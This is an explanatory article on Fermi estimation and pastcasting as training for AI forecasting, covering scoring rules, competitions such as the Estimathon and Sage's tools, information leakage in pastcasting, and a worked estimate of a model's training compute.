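# Fermi estimation and pastcasting as training for AI forecasting

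## Why people who forecast AI practise on questions with known answers

AI forecasting means predicting developments in artificial intelligence with stated probabilities or ranges. A forecaster might put a 30% chance on an AI system running a profitable company without human help before 2030, or give a range that she is 80% sure will contain the cost of the largest training run of 2028. Hernandez and Ding, in *Why Care About Forecasting?*, a chapter from a course at Berkeley, define forecasting as estimating the probability of "a well defined outcome by some date". Having to wait for that date makes it hard to improve. A forecaster who answers a question about 2030 may not learn whether her answer was any good until then, when she has probably forgotten how she arrived at it.

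The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how long forecasters can wait to learn whether they were right. In 2022 its organisers asked 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people who did outstandingly well in earlier tournaments), to forecast 172 questions, most of them about threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong* about three years later, 38 of those questions had resolved, meaning that their outcomes were settled. The next batch comes due in 2030. It includes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, and neither group can yet learn which forecast was better.

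A forecaster learns very little from one outcome, which makes the delay matter more. Suppose she makes thirty unrelated claims about AI in a year, each at 70%. If her confidence is exactly right, 21 will come true on average, but the count will fall between 19 and 23 only about two times in three. A colleague who also says 70% but is right only 60% of the time will have a count in that range about four times in ten. Telling the two apart with any confidence takes well over a hundred questions. Developers of forecasting software have the same problem. FutureSearch, in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), describes live rankings of its forecasting agent as "the slowest feedback loop in AI". The company changes a prompt today and sees the result months later, when the news, the mix of questions and the rival bots have all changed.

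Many AI questions resolve soon enough to give forecasters quick feedback, such as which company's model will top a given leaderboard at the end of next month. But these questions often feel less important, and they may differ in kind from the ones that matter. Next month's leaderboard depends mostly on release schedules, while the share of office work that AI systems do in 2035 depends on investment, law and research that nobody has done yet. Live forecasting platforms also tend to reward people who update constantly and react first to the news, but long-range forecasters need other skills more.

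The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on risks to humanity by 2100. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so short-run skill may still help over the long run, but so far short-run scores have not helped anyone decide which long-run view to trust. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a new generation of forecasting tournaments, argues that long-term debates tend to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims.

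### Two exercises with quick answers

Fermi estimation and pastcasting both cut the wait to minutes, because the person who sets the question already has the answer.

A Fermi estimate is a rough figure for an unknown quantity, made by splitting the question into simpler parts, estimating each and combining the results. This method is called decomposition. For example, if each AI chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a one-gigawatt data centre can run roughly 700,000 chips. If the estimate turns out to be wrong by a factor of five, the forecaster can check each part to find which one caused the error.

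Pastcasting means forecasting a question that has already resolved, without knowing the outcome and using only information from before a set date, called the vantage date. For example, a pastcaster with a vantage date of 1 July 2022 might estimate the probability that an AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, while the question was still open, superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts gave it 8.6%. A pastcaster sees the outcome immediately after entering a forecast.

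Pastcasting works only if the forecaster doesn't know the answer, and most people who follow AI remember this example. The people who most want to practise on AI questions are also the most likely to know how the famous ones turned out. A pastcaster can also stumble on the answer while researching the question. Forecasters call it leakage when information from after the vantage date reaches the person or program making the forecast, for instance through a web page that was updated later. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited the date filters in Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each and found pervasive leakage.

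Researchers who build language models that forecast also use pastcasting, which they sometimes call retrospective forecasting. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make financial forecasts, contrasts it with live forecasting, in which forecasters record their predictions before the outcome and then wait. Language models have one advantage over people in pastcasting. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, a model's training data stop at a date that the developer usually announces, so the model cannot have learned about later events from that training. Researchers can therefore test it immediately on questions that have resolved since that date, as long as they keep it off the open internet. People have no such cutoff, so researchers have to trust them to skip questions whose answers they remember.

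### Turning a forecast into a score

The most common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Some authors add the squared differences for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and makes the range 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. A reported Brier score of 0.2 may therefore be respectable or very good, depending on which version the author used.

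The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 (the logarithm of the remaining 30%) if it does not.

Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected score is

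p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report has no effect on p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Under many natural-looking rules, honest reporting doesn't minimise the expected penalty. For example, practising in a tournament that penalised people by the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome would teach them to exaggerate, because someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

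The Brier score and the log score treat unlikely events differently. FutureSearch points out that a Brier score changes little between a forecast of 3% and one of 0.3%, even though the odds differ tenfold. If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.94 and 0.99, both very poor and nearly the same, while the log scores are −3.5 and −5.8. A forecast of 0% would get a log score of minus infinity. This matters to anyone who mainly worries about improbable catastrophes, because practising under the Brier score gives forecasters little reason to distinguish small probabilities from tiny ones.

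### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often her claims prove true. About 70% of the claims she holds at 70% confidence should be true, and about 80% of her 80% ranges should contain the true figure. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can easily achieve it without knowing anything about the subject.

Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast whether the same 100 AI products will launch on schedule, and 50 do. Anna says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, because half of the products launched on schedule, but her forecasts are useless for planning. Ben says 90% for 50 of the products and 10% for the rest. Of those he put at 90%, 45 launched on schedule, and of those he put at 10%, five did, so he is perfectly calibrated too. But Ben largely separated the products that launched on schedule from those that didn't, and his average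 Brier score on the 0 to 1 version is 0.09, compared with Anna's 0.25.

Unlike Anna, Ben shows discrimination, meaning that he tends to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Some authors call this resolution. In *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, the appendix to their book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) say that long-run accuracy requires both calibration and discrimination.

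Discrimination comes from several simpler skills. One is choosing a base rate, which means asking how often similar things happen before asking what is special about the present case. Another is extrapolating trends, which is harder to improve on than it sounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple algorithm that carried the current trend forward, partly because many of the quantities moved slowly. Forecasters also have to weigh sources, such as a company's account of its own model against an outsider's test of it, and break a problem into parts when they can't answer it directly.

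The exercises differ in which of these they can plausibly train. In the table below, "trivia" means ordinary calibration practice, where a player answers factual questions and gives a confidence level or range for each answer.

| Skill | Fermi estimation | Pastcasting | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | If the player gives ranges | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Only indirectly | Yes | No; it depends on what the player happens to know |
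| Choosing base rates | Sometimes, for one of the parts | Yes | No |
| Extrapolating trends | When the quantity is growing | Yes | No |
| Weighing sources | Rarely; most players work from memory | Yes | No |
| Splitting a problem | Yes, constantly | When the question allows it | No |

Trivia games can teach calibration but not research, because players have nothing to investigate. Asked which of two rivers is longer, a player consults their memory and decides how far to trust it. They get outcome feedback, which is the right answer after each question. If the game keeps a tally, they also get performance feedback, which is their own record, such as how often their claims at 80% were true. After a few hundred questions they may well have learned what being 80% sure feels like, but they have had no reason to look for a base rate or question a newspaper report. Trivia games also seldom show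 players how others did on the same questions, whereas a pastcaster can compare themselves with the crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of everyone who answered the question on a forecasting platform. Trivia and forecasting practice do overlap when a player works out an unfamiliar number from its parts, which is Fermi estimation.

The "yes" entries for pastcasting describe what its designers hope for. A pastcaster can practise all these skills, but he gets one score at the end, and he can't tell from it whether he went wrong in his base rate or in his reading of the news. A Fermi player can check each part of his estimate separately. If he doesn't, he may miss a case that Tetlock and Gardner warn about, where errors happen to cancel and produce a right answer.

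### Where the exercises came from

Fermi estimation is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Conrad (2017), in *Physics Puzzler*, says that Fermi set questions of this kind for introductory classes, who had to answer without books. The best-known asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, and NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* works through it. Three million people, at four to a family, make 750,000 families. If one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, services 1,000 a year. If each piano is tuned once a year, Chicago needs about 150 tuners. NASA expects such an answer to be wrong by no more than a factor of two or three, which is enough to rule out 15 tuners or 1,500.

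Fermi's most famous estimate was of the strength of the blast at the first atomic bomb test. He dropped scraps of paper from about six feet as the blast wave passed. *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, his account of the test, records that they shifted about two and a half metres, which he took to mean a blast equal to ten thousand tons of TNT. *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) puts that at about 40% of the yield that radiochemists later derived, though their figure includes radiation that adds nothing to the blast. Katz could find no account of how Fermi got from the paper's movement to the tonnage, so the story is a poor example of showing one's working.

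Fermi estimation reached forecasting largely through Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who ran large forecasting tournaments. In their book, Tetlock and Gardner tell aspiring forecasters to break intractable problems into tractable ones, and they describe "Fermi-izing" as part of a superforecaster's job. Their light-hearted example is Peter Backus, a single man in London who started with the city's six million people, multiplied by fractions for sex, age, education and mutual attraction, and ended with about 26 possible partners. The book's rounded fractions multiply to about 20, which is close enough for a Fermi estimate. In its summary of Tetlock's work, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, repeats the advice to break problems down.

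Pastcasting as a public game is much more recent. Eli Lifland and Aaron Ho founded an organisation called Sage in 2022, with Misha Yagudin advising part-time, and first planned to pay a team to forecast questions useful to researchers. That went poorly, partly because they struggled to write questions about AI governance that could be resolved. They turned to training tools instead and built a pastcasting site the same year. It became part of *Quantified Intuitions*, a collection that also includes a trivia-based calibration game. *The Estimation Game*, a monthly set of Fermi questions, followed in 2023, with the modest aim of making players more comfortable putting numbers on things.

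Tetlock and Gardner compare learning to forecast to learning to ride a bicycle, which nobody can learn from a manual and which takes practice with clear feedback. Fermi estimation and pastcasting both provide that feedback because the answers are already known. But someone who spends a month estimating numbers of piano tuners and forecasting the elections of 2019 may get better only at those kinds of question. The case for both exercises therefore depends on what psychologists call transfer, which is improvement on a task other than the one practised. Here, practice on questions with known answers would have to improve forecasts where the answer is still unknown, and forecasts about AI in particular.

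## How Fermi estimation competitions work

In a Fermi estimation competition, all players get the same list of quantities to estimate and a time limit. They usually can't look anything up, so they build each answer from figures they remember or can guess. Competitions differ mainly in how they score answers. Scoring matters for training because players soon learn to answer in whatever way earns the most points.

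### Four competitions

Sage's Estimation Game is the easiest to join. Each monthly round has ten questions and takes 10 to 40 minutes, depending on how long players talk, according to Quantified Intuitions' *Announcing the first monthly Estimation Game*. People play alone or with friends and compare scores on a global leaderboard. They can work in their heads, on paper, or in Guesstimate or Squiggle, two tools for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Local groups can split into teams of two to five and can choose an earlier round from the archive, which includes one on AI, according to *Play the Estimation Game to Improve your Decision-Making Abilities*. That notice still described monthly rounds in November 2025, but it is unclear whether Sage has continued them in 2026.

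A weakness of all these games is that a high score partly reflects what a player happens to know. One player of the first round pointed this out about a question on Californian zip codes, which gave Americans a head start because they already knew how many digits a zip code has.

Science Olympiad, an American competition for school teams, has an event called Fermi Questions, in which pairs of students estimate quantities such as the number of drops of water in Lake Erie. Under the rules in Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* (2024), they have 50 minutes and can use only pens and scrap paper. They write down only the power of ten, so an answer of 3.67 × 10⁷ becomes 7. The right exponent earns five points, an exponent one away earns three, and an exponent two away earns one. The event may be dormant, since in September 2026 Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* page still linked to the 2024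 rules and listed no later practice tests. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses 1,000 of the event's questions to test language models.

The trading firm Jane Street runs the Estimathon, in which teams usually have 30 minutes for 13 problems. Sample questions from UC San Diego's *Jane Street Estimathon Monday January 30th* (2023) include the number of stop signs in New York City and the number of babies born in 1900. Teams answer with intervals, and an interval is "good" if it contains the true value. Liang and Liu (2024), in *Advanced 1 Competition Winter 2024*, a handout for young mathematicians at UCLA, give the scoring formula:

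score = (10 + the sum of ⌊max/min⌋ over all good intervals) × 2^(13 − number of good intervals)

The lowest score wins. The brackets around max/min mean "round down", so an interval from 100 to 350 adds 3 to the sum. Every problem that a team misses or leaves blank doubles its score. A team with 13 exact answers would score 23, and a team with no good intervals would score 81,920. Without the 10 at the start, a team that got everything wrong would score zero and win.

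Teams have 18 submissions for the 13 problems, and only the last one for each problem counts, so they can revise up to five answers. Some editions show a live scoreboard, which a team can use to work out whether its latest interval was good.

The Mathematical Association of America put an Estimathon on the programme of its annual meeting in August 2025 (MAA, 2025), and the schedule that Math Prize for Girls had online in June 2026 lists another. Most Estimathon questions concern facts about the world or pure arithmetic, but Erevna's *Open Estimathon*, a 2021 event at Harvard, advertised a separate track of "predictive questions", which is closer to forecasting.

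The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a ten-day workshop for mathematically talented 16- to 19-year-olds, has also held a Fermi tournament. Its curriculum includes game theory, cryptography, and the evaluation of AI systems, according to Borderless' *The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*.

### Games built on AI quantities

Markus Anderljung, who works on AI governance, has built *AI Calibration Training*, a game in which every question is about AI. Players give 90% intervals for quantities such as computing power, dates, benchmark results and costs. Each question is worth 0 to 100 points. Players get a base score if their interval contains the true value, plus a bonus if the interval is narrow. If the interval misses, the penalty grows with its distance from the true value. The final score is the average over all questions.

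At the end, players also get performance feedback in the form of a calibration analysis. The Estimathon can't offer this because its players never state how confident they are. But as with any forecasting record, the analysis is not very informative when it covers only a few questions.

A simpler browser game, which its maker wrote with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, is meant to teach the figures themselves. It covers training costs, energy use, operation counts, doubling times and time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI system can complete. The maker thinks that people who reason about AI should know a number of these figures, and has asked players for corrections to the questions and suggestions for the scoring. Fermi estimates do require such knowledge, since nobody can estimate a data centre's electricity bill without some idea of how much power a chip uses.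 But many AI figures go out of date within months, so a player who learns them from an old answer key may repeat the errors in later estimates.

### Working out a training run

Suppose a game asks how many arithmetic operations Google used to train Gemini Ultra 1.0, the largest of its first Gemini models. A player can split the question like this:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

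Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run actually achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The player guesses 50,000 chips, and remembers that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. She assumes 50% utilisation and a run of 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds. The product is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2.6 million ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

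Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, gives a median estimate of about 7.7 × 10²⁵ for this model. The player's estimate is within 20% of that, which looks like an excellent result.

The parts of her estimate were wrong, though. Google trained the model on its own TPU v4 chips, which perform at most about 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 50% utilisation, 50,000 of them would have needed about 130 days to reach Epoch's figure. The player had assumed chips that were nearly four times too fast and a training run that was more than four times too short, so the errors almost cancelled. She has to check each part to learn which chips Google uses and that training runs can last for months.

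Even with the right chip, she would have to know which number format the training run used, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here. Google has not published the total, so the true answer is also uncertain, and another figure attributed to Epoch for the same model is around 9 × 10²⁵. A game that asks this question therefore scores players against somebody else's estimate.

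To forecast the largest training run of 2028, a player would use the same formula with guesses about that year's chips, speeds and durations. Practising on past models teaches her the formula and typical values, but not how fast those values will change.

### From parts to a range

Most games that score intervals leave players to work out how wide an interval should be. Suppose the player is 90% sure of each estimate to within some factor, which is 2 for the number of chips and the duration, and 1.5 for the utilisation. For simplicity, she treats the speed as known.

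A beginner may multiply all the low values together for the bottom of the range and all the high values for the top. The result is a factor of 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6 either way, or roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁶. This is too wide for a 90% interval, because it assumes that all three guesses go wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the player should square the logarithms of the factors, add them and take the square root:

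√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 1.06

That corresponds to a factor of about 2.9 in either direction, so her 90% interval runs from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶. The interval contains Epoch's figure only by luck, because she was wrong about the chips. Her real error was treating the speed as known, and no rule for combining ranges would have corrected that.

### The same answer under different rules

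*SHARE* (2026), a paper on engineering education, notes that graders typically score Fermi problems on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, an answer ten times too high is as bad as one ten times too low. Some games score by plain differences instead. The blog Math with Bad Drawings describes one in which players answer with intervals, and its author accepts that ratios are fairer when the size of the answer is in doubt. Measured by difference, the interval from 1 to 1,000 is narrower than the one from 300 to 1,500, even though the first spans a factor of 1,000 and the second a factor of five.

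*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) gives a proper scoring rule for intervals on a logarithmic scale. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 0.05 × log(high/low), plus the logarithm of the factor by which the interval missed if the truth falls outside it. Each unit of log width that a player adds to the top of her interval increases her penalty by 0.05, but reduces it by a full unit if the truth lies higher still. Raising the top therefore lowers her expected penalty until she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the truth lies above it. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so her best choice is the 90% interval that she believes has a 5% chance of missing on each side.

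The table shows how five answers to the Gemini question would score if the accepted value is 7.7 × 10²⁵. For Science Olympiad, the player submits the geometric midpoint of the interval, which is the square root of low × high. For the Estimathon, the team has ten good intervals on the other twelve problems, with ratios that add up to 30. The last column uses base-10 logarithms, and lower is better there too.

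| Answer | Science Olympiad (higher is better) | Estimathon, team's final score (lower is better) | Greenberg's logarithmic rule, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 5 | 192 | 0.05 |
| Too wide: 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 5 | 300 | 0.08 |
| Absurdly wide: 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ | 5 | 40,160 | 0.20 |
| Narrow, just misses: 6 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 320 | 0.04 |
| Narrow, far off: 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 320 | 1.60 |

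Science Olympiad's rule takes no account of uncertainty, so four of the five answers get full marks. Students practise finding the right order of magnitude, but have no reason to consider how sure they are. The rounding can also give a closer answer a lower score. A student who answers 4.5 × 10²⁵ writes 25 and loses two points for being off by a factor of 1.7, while one who answers 4 × 10²⁶ writes 26 and gets full marks with an answer five times the true value. The rule rounds up from 5, whereas the halfway point between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2. Moving the cut-off there would make the rounding fairer, but answers just either side of it would still get different scores.

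A tolerance band scores an answer by its distance from the true value, which avoids a sudden change in score at the boundary between powers of ten. Players might get full marks within a factor of two and half marks within a factor of five. This would score both students above fairly. But a band alone gives players no reason to think about their uncertainty, so in TraderMath's *Fermi Estimation Game*, on a commercial training site, players give an interval. Their score depends on how far the interval's geometric midpoint is from the true value and how wide the interval is.

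The Estimathon heavily penalizes intervals that are wider than necessary. In the example, a good interval improves the team's score only if its ratio is below 40, the value of the bracket in the formula before the team adds this problem. A team that can't narrow an answer down that far should leave it blank. But an interval that barely misses the answer scores the same as one that misses by a lot. Because ratios are rounded down, any good interval spanning less than a factor of two also counts the same as an exact answer, so players have no reason to narrow it further.

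Estimathon players also don't learn what 90% confidence feels like, because the best interval depends on how well the team knows the quantity and how it has done on the other problems. In the example, a team whose 90% range is a factor of 2.9 either way would get the best expected score from an interval it is just under 90% sure of. A team whose 90% range is a factor of eight either way should submit an interval it is only about 64% sure of. This is good practice in weighing the risk of a miss against the penalty for a wide interval, but a player who chooses intervals this way in a game that asks for 90% intervals will look overconfident.

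Greenberg's logarithmic rule is the only one of the three that accounts for both width and distance. Under it, the player whose narrow range just missed still scored slightly better than the careful player, but over many questions the penalties for her far-off misses would add up.

Greenberg found that the rule has drawbacks for a training game when he was building a calibration app. One terrible answer can wipe out the points from a long run of good ones, because the penalty has no limit. Players who give an enormous interval to show that they don't know the answer lose heavily. Users also found it confusing to lose points when their interval contained the truth. He suspects that players learn faster from scores they understand immediately, but he bases this on user tests and animal research, not on an experiment with forecasters.

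Anderljung's game limits scores to between 0 and 100 points, which prevents unlimited losses. But a player who expects to score zero if she misses loses no more points by missing further, so she may gamble on a narrow interval. Whether this happens depends on the size of the bonus and the penalty.

### A competition without right answers

In February 2025 the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) offered a prize for Fermi estimates in its *$300 Fermi Model Competition*. Entrants chose their own question and submitted a model, which could be a few lines of arithmetic or a program. Nobody checked the estimates against true values. Instead, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each entry three times on four criteria. Surprise made up 40% of the score, while robustness, quality, and relevance to the rationalist and effective altruism communities made up 20% each. QURI could deduct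 up to the whole score from entries that tried to game the judge, but it penalised nobody.

The winning entry estimated that climate migration would produce nearly 300,000 extra patents over 30 years, worth about $148 billion. *Fermi Model Competition Evaluation Results* includes Claude's reasons for its ratings. Claude questioned some of the entry's assumptions, such as that 15% of migrants would move to centres of innovation, but rated it about 7 out of 10 for robustness. Claude's reasons for finding the entry surprising follow the entrant's own summary almost point by point. Entrants who told the judge why their result was surprising may have had an advantage over those who had a surprising result but didn't explain why.

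The ranking was also fragile. The top two of the eight entries were about 0.2 points apart, and the winner took first place only after a participant found an error in QURI's calculations. QURI then gave the runner-up $100.

Competitors in this format practise choosing a question, stating their assumptions and explaining a model to a reader. These skills are useful to a forecaster, but competitors never find out whether their estimates were accurate. The weight given to surprise could also teach a bad habit, because an estimate that contradicts what informed people expect is often wrong. In defence of the weighting, one can argue that readers learn little from a model that gives the expected answer, and that the other criteria should keep merely odd entries from scoring well.

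Unlike a game with an answer key, the format allows questions whose answers nobody knows. One entrant estimated that 380,000 to 6.3 million person-years of work have gone into AI research so far, with a mean of 1.5 million. After asking Claude for improvements, the entrant revised the model to account for periods when AI research stagnated, which changed the range to roughly 150,000 to 5.4 million and the mean to 1.7 million. Nobody can say which version is closer to the truth, but readers can see which assumptions changed and dispute them.

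## How pastcasting competitions work

Every question in a pastcasting competition has a definite answer that anyone could look up. The organiser's main job is to stop players from finding it before they forecast. Sage built much of its pastcasting site to prevent this.

### A round on Sage's site

The site takes resolved questions from the public forecasting platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. It shows the player a question and a vantage date. For example, the question might be whether the European Union's AI Act will become law by the end of 2023, with a vantage date of 1 June 2023. The player has to work out how far the bill had got by that day and how long such bills usually take.

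Players can do research with a tool called Vantage Search. It first lists pages that a search service dates to before the vantage date. It then looks up those pages in the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, because the live versions may have changed since. The archive lookup is much slower, so some players read the first list without waiting for it.

The player then enters a probability. The site immediately shows him how the question resolved and scores his forecast against the crowd forecast from the vantage date. If he already knows the outcome, he can skip the question. Sage planned to show widely known questions less often. Friends can also compete by forecasting the same questions at the same time.

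Early users disagreed about how useful pastcasting was. One thought it would be worth an hour a day for someone who forecasts a lot. Another found the search awkward and couldn't tell whether pastcasting helped more than ordinary forecasting would.

It is unclear whether the site still runs in 2026. *Sage Future*, Sage's page on a donation platform, lists Quantified Intuitions among its projects but doesn't mention pastcasting. Open Philanthropy's *Sage software tools for forecasting* records a $550,000 grant to develop and maintain Quantified Intuitions and Sage's other tools. A group can play without the site if one member hosts, picking a resolved question, copying out the old crowd forecast and revealing the answer at the end.

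### Scoring against the crowd

Sage uses relative log scoring, which compares the probabilities that the player and the crowd gave to what actually happened:

relative log score = ln(player's probability ÷ crowd's probability)

A player who copies the crowd scores zero. Suppose the crowd says 60% and the player says 80%. If the event happens, he gains ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. If it doesn't, he loses ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, because he gave that outcome 20% and the crowd gave it 40%.

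If the true probability is p, his expected score is 0.29p − 0.69(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above about 71%, so he can expect to gain only if his forecast of 80% is closer to p than the crowd's 60%.

The rule is proper because the player can't change the crowd's forecast. He can only improve his own log score, and the best way to do that is to report what he believes. The table shows how other answers score when the crowd's forecast is 60%.

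| Player's forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true probability is 60% | Average score if the true probability is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.18 | 0.22 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.29 | −0.69 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.46 | −2.08 | −0.56 | −0.05 |

If the crowd is at 60%, a player who says 95% when the true probability is 80% loses to it on average, even though he was right that its forecast was too low. A player can gain at most 0.51 against that crowd if the event happens, but there is no limit to how much he can lose. Forecasting platforms have the same problem with log scores. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform adds a thin uniform layer to every forecast of a continuous quantity to prevent extreme scores. A pastcasting host could get a similar effect on yes-or-no questions by allowing only forecasts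 from 1% to 99%.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) relates differences in log scores to Kelly betting, a rule for choosing stakes that maximises the expected logarithm of a gambler's money. A Kelly bettor who believed 80% and could bet at the crowd's 60% would stake half his money. He would end up with 1.33 times his original money if the event happened and half of it if not, and the logarithms of those multiples are 0.29 and −0.69. If the true probability is 80%, the logarithm averages 0.09, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

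Even a large advantage takes many questions to detect. If the true probability were 80% on every question and the crowd always said 60%, a player who always said 80% would need about 75 questions before his average was two standard errors above zero. If the true probability and his forecasts were both 65%, and the crowd still said 60%, he would need roughly 1,500. At ten minutes a question, that is 250 hours of pastcasting. A live forecaster might need many years to collect as many resolved questions.

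Most players should expect to score below zero at first, because the crowd forecast combines the work of many people. One participant in a live Metaculus tournament, writing on the blog Entropic Thoughts, concluded that an ordinary person with limited training shouldn't expect a positive score there. The participant's Brier score improved from 0.23 in the first third of the tournament to 0.15 in the rest, but he or she couldn't tell whether the cause was learning, luck or easier questions. Some rivals scored better by skipping the hard questions. Pastcasters can do the same with the skip button, since nobody checks whether they really knew the answer.

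Live tournaments score forecasts day by day. Under one set of Metaculus tournament rules, a forecaster's score on a question is the average of their daily relative log scores, and their prize also depends on how many days they had a forecast in place. Pastcasters make one forecast from one date, so they don't practice updating it as evidence arrives.

### How the answer gets out

Search results are the most obvious way for the answer to leak. Players who don't wait for Vantage Search's archived copies rely on a date filter alone, and such filters did badly in the audit of Google and DuckDuckGo. Archived copies exclude later edits to a page, but the ranking of results can still hint at the answer. For example, a search engine may put an obscure start-up's old press release at the top because the company later became famous. A host can avoid both problems by preparing a packet of articles from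 before the vantage date, but the host knows the answer, and that may influence which articles go in.

A question's text can give away the outcome. One early user of Sage's site looked at 30 questions and found the outcome in the descriptions of two. Even a few leaks matter because real advantages over the crowd are small. Suppose a player matches the crowd on 28 questions, and on the other two reads the answer and says 99% when the crowd says 60%. The player's average score over the 30 is 0.03, about six times what an honest player averages by correctly saying 65% when the crowd says 60%. The remedy is to use the question text as it stood on the vantage date, or to have someone who isn't playing check every description for leaks first.

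Half-remembered outcomes are harder to deal with, since the skip button only helps players who realize they know the answer. In the AI Act example, a player may remember that the Act passed but not that it became law only in 2024, and so forecast too high. The user who found the search awkward described mistakes like this, in which they knew that something had happened but didn't realize it was after the deadline.

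Skipping also changes the mix of questions that remain, because people remember things that happened better than things that didn't. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolved "yes", and a player remembers 20 of those 30 but only 10 of the 70 that resolved "no". After he skips the ones he remembers, only 10 of the remaining 70 questions resolved "yes", or 14% instead of 30%. A player who notices this can beat the crowd by lowering every forecast, on the grounds that he would probably have heard about the event if it had happened, but that reasoning is useless for forecasting the future.

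Sage relies on players not to cheat. When a user asked what would stop somebody from pretending not to know an answer, the developers replied that they had no general solution and intended the site mainly for training and for playing against people one trusts. This is reasonable for a training tool, where cheaters mostly waste their own time, but a public leaderboard or a cash prize would need closer supervision than the site offers.

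### Why AI questions are the hardest to pastcast

All these problems are worse for AI questions, because the keenest players remember how the famous questions turned out. A player who skips every question they recognise has few important ones left to answer.

He also knows how the story went in general, and no button can remove that. Take the question about the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters put at 2.3% in 2022. A player in 2026 who had somehow missed the result would still know that language models improved enormously in those years. If he said 50% for that reason, he would score ln(0.5/0.023) = 3.1 against the superforecasters. A player who is right to say 80% when the crowd says 60% needs more than 30 questions to earn as much. This score would show only that he had lived through 2023 and 2024. (Language models have a similar advantage when their training data run past the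 vantage date.)

Players can reduce the problem by choosing narrower questions. Many people who follow AI remember that a model beat a benchmark, but few remember its exact score, how many papers a conference received that year or how long a data centre waited for its grid connection. Such questions still require base rates and trends. Players can also practise on subjects they don't follow, where they won't remember what happened, as Shell did when it trained geologists on old drilling files. However, the skill may not carry over to AI.

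### Questions that nobody asked

A pastcaster can only answer questions that somebody thought to write. Question writers on forecasting platforms choose events that people are already discussing, so a set of old questions contains few of the developments that surprised everyone. A player can become good at judging whether a bill will pass on time without practising the harder skill of noticing that an important question is missing.

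Time also skews the set of resolved questions. Imagine 100 questions from 2022 that each ask whether some event will happen within ten years, and suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening, with a constant yearly risk. After four years, about 24 of the questions will have resolved "yes", and the other 76 will still be open. A pastcaster who plays only resolved questions would see the answer "yes" every time and would conclude that 50% was far too low.

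The host can fix this by using only questions whose deadline has passed, whatever their outcome. However, this removes most of the long-range questions, which AI forecasters care about most. To include some questions that nobody asked at the time, the host can take a newspaper from the vantage date, write a question from each of the first ten articles, and only then look up what happened. If he starts from events he remembers, players can infer from his choice of subject that something notable happened.

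### Committing to a forecast before seeing the outcome

A reader could instead read a history of AI and ask at each turning point what they would have predicted. This needs no special search tool, but it suffers from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it.

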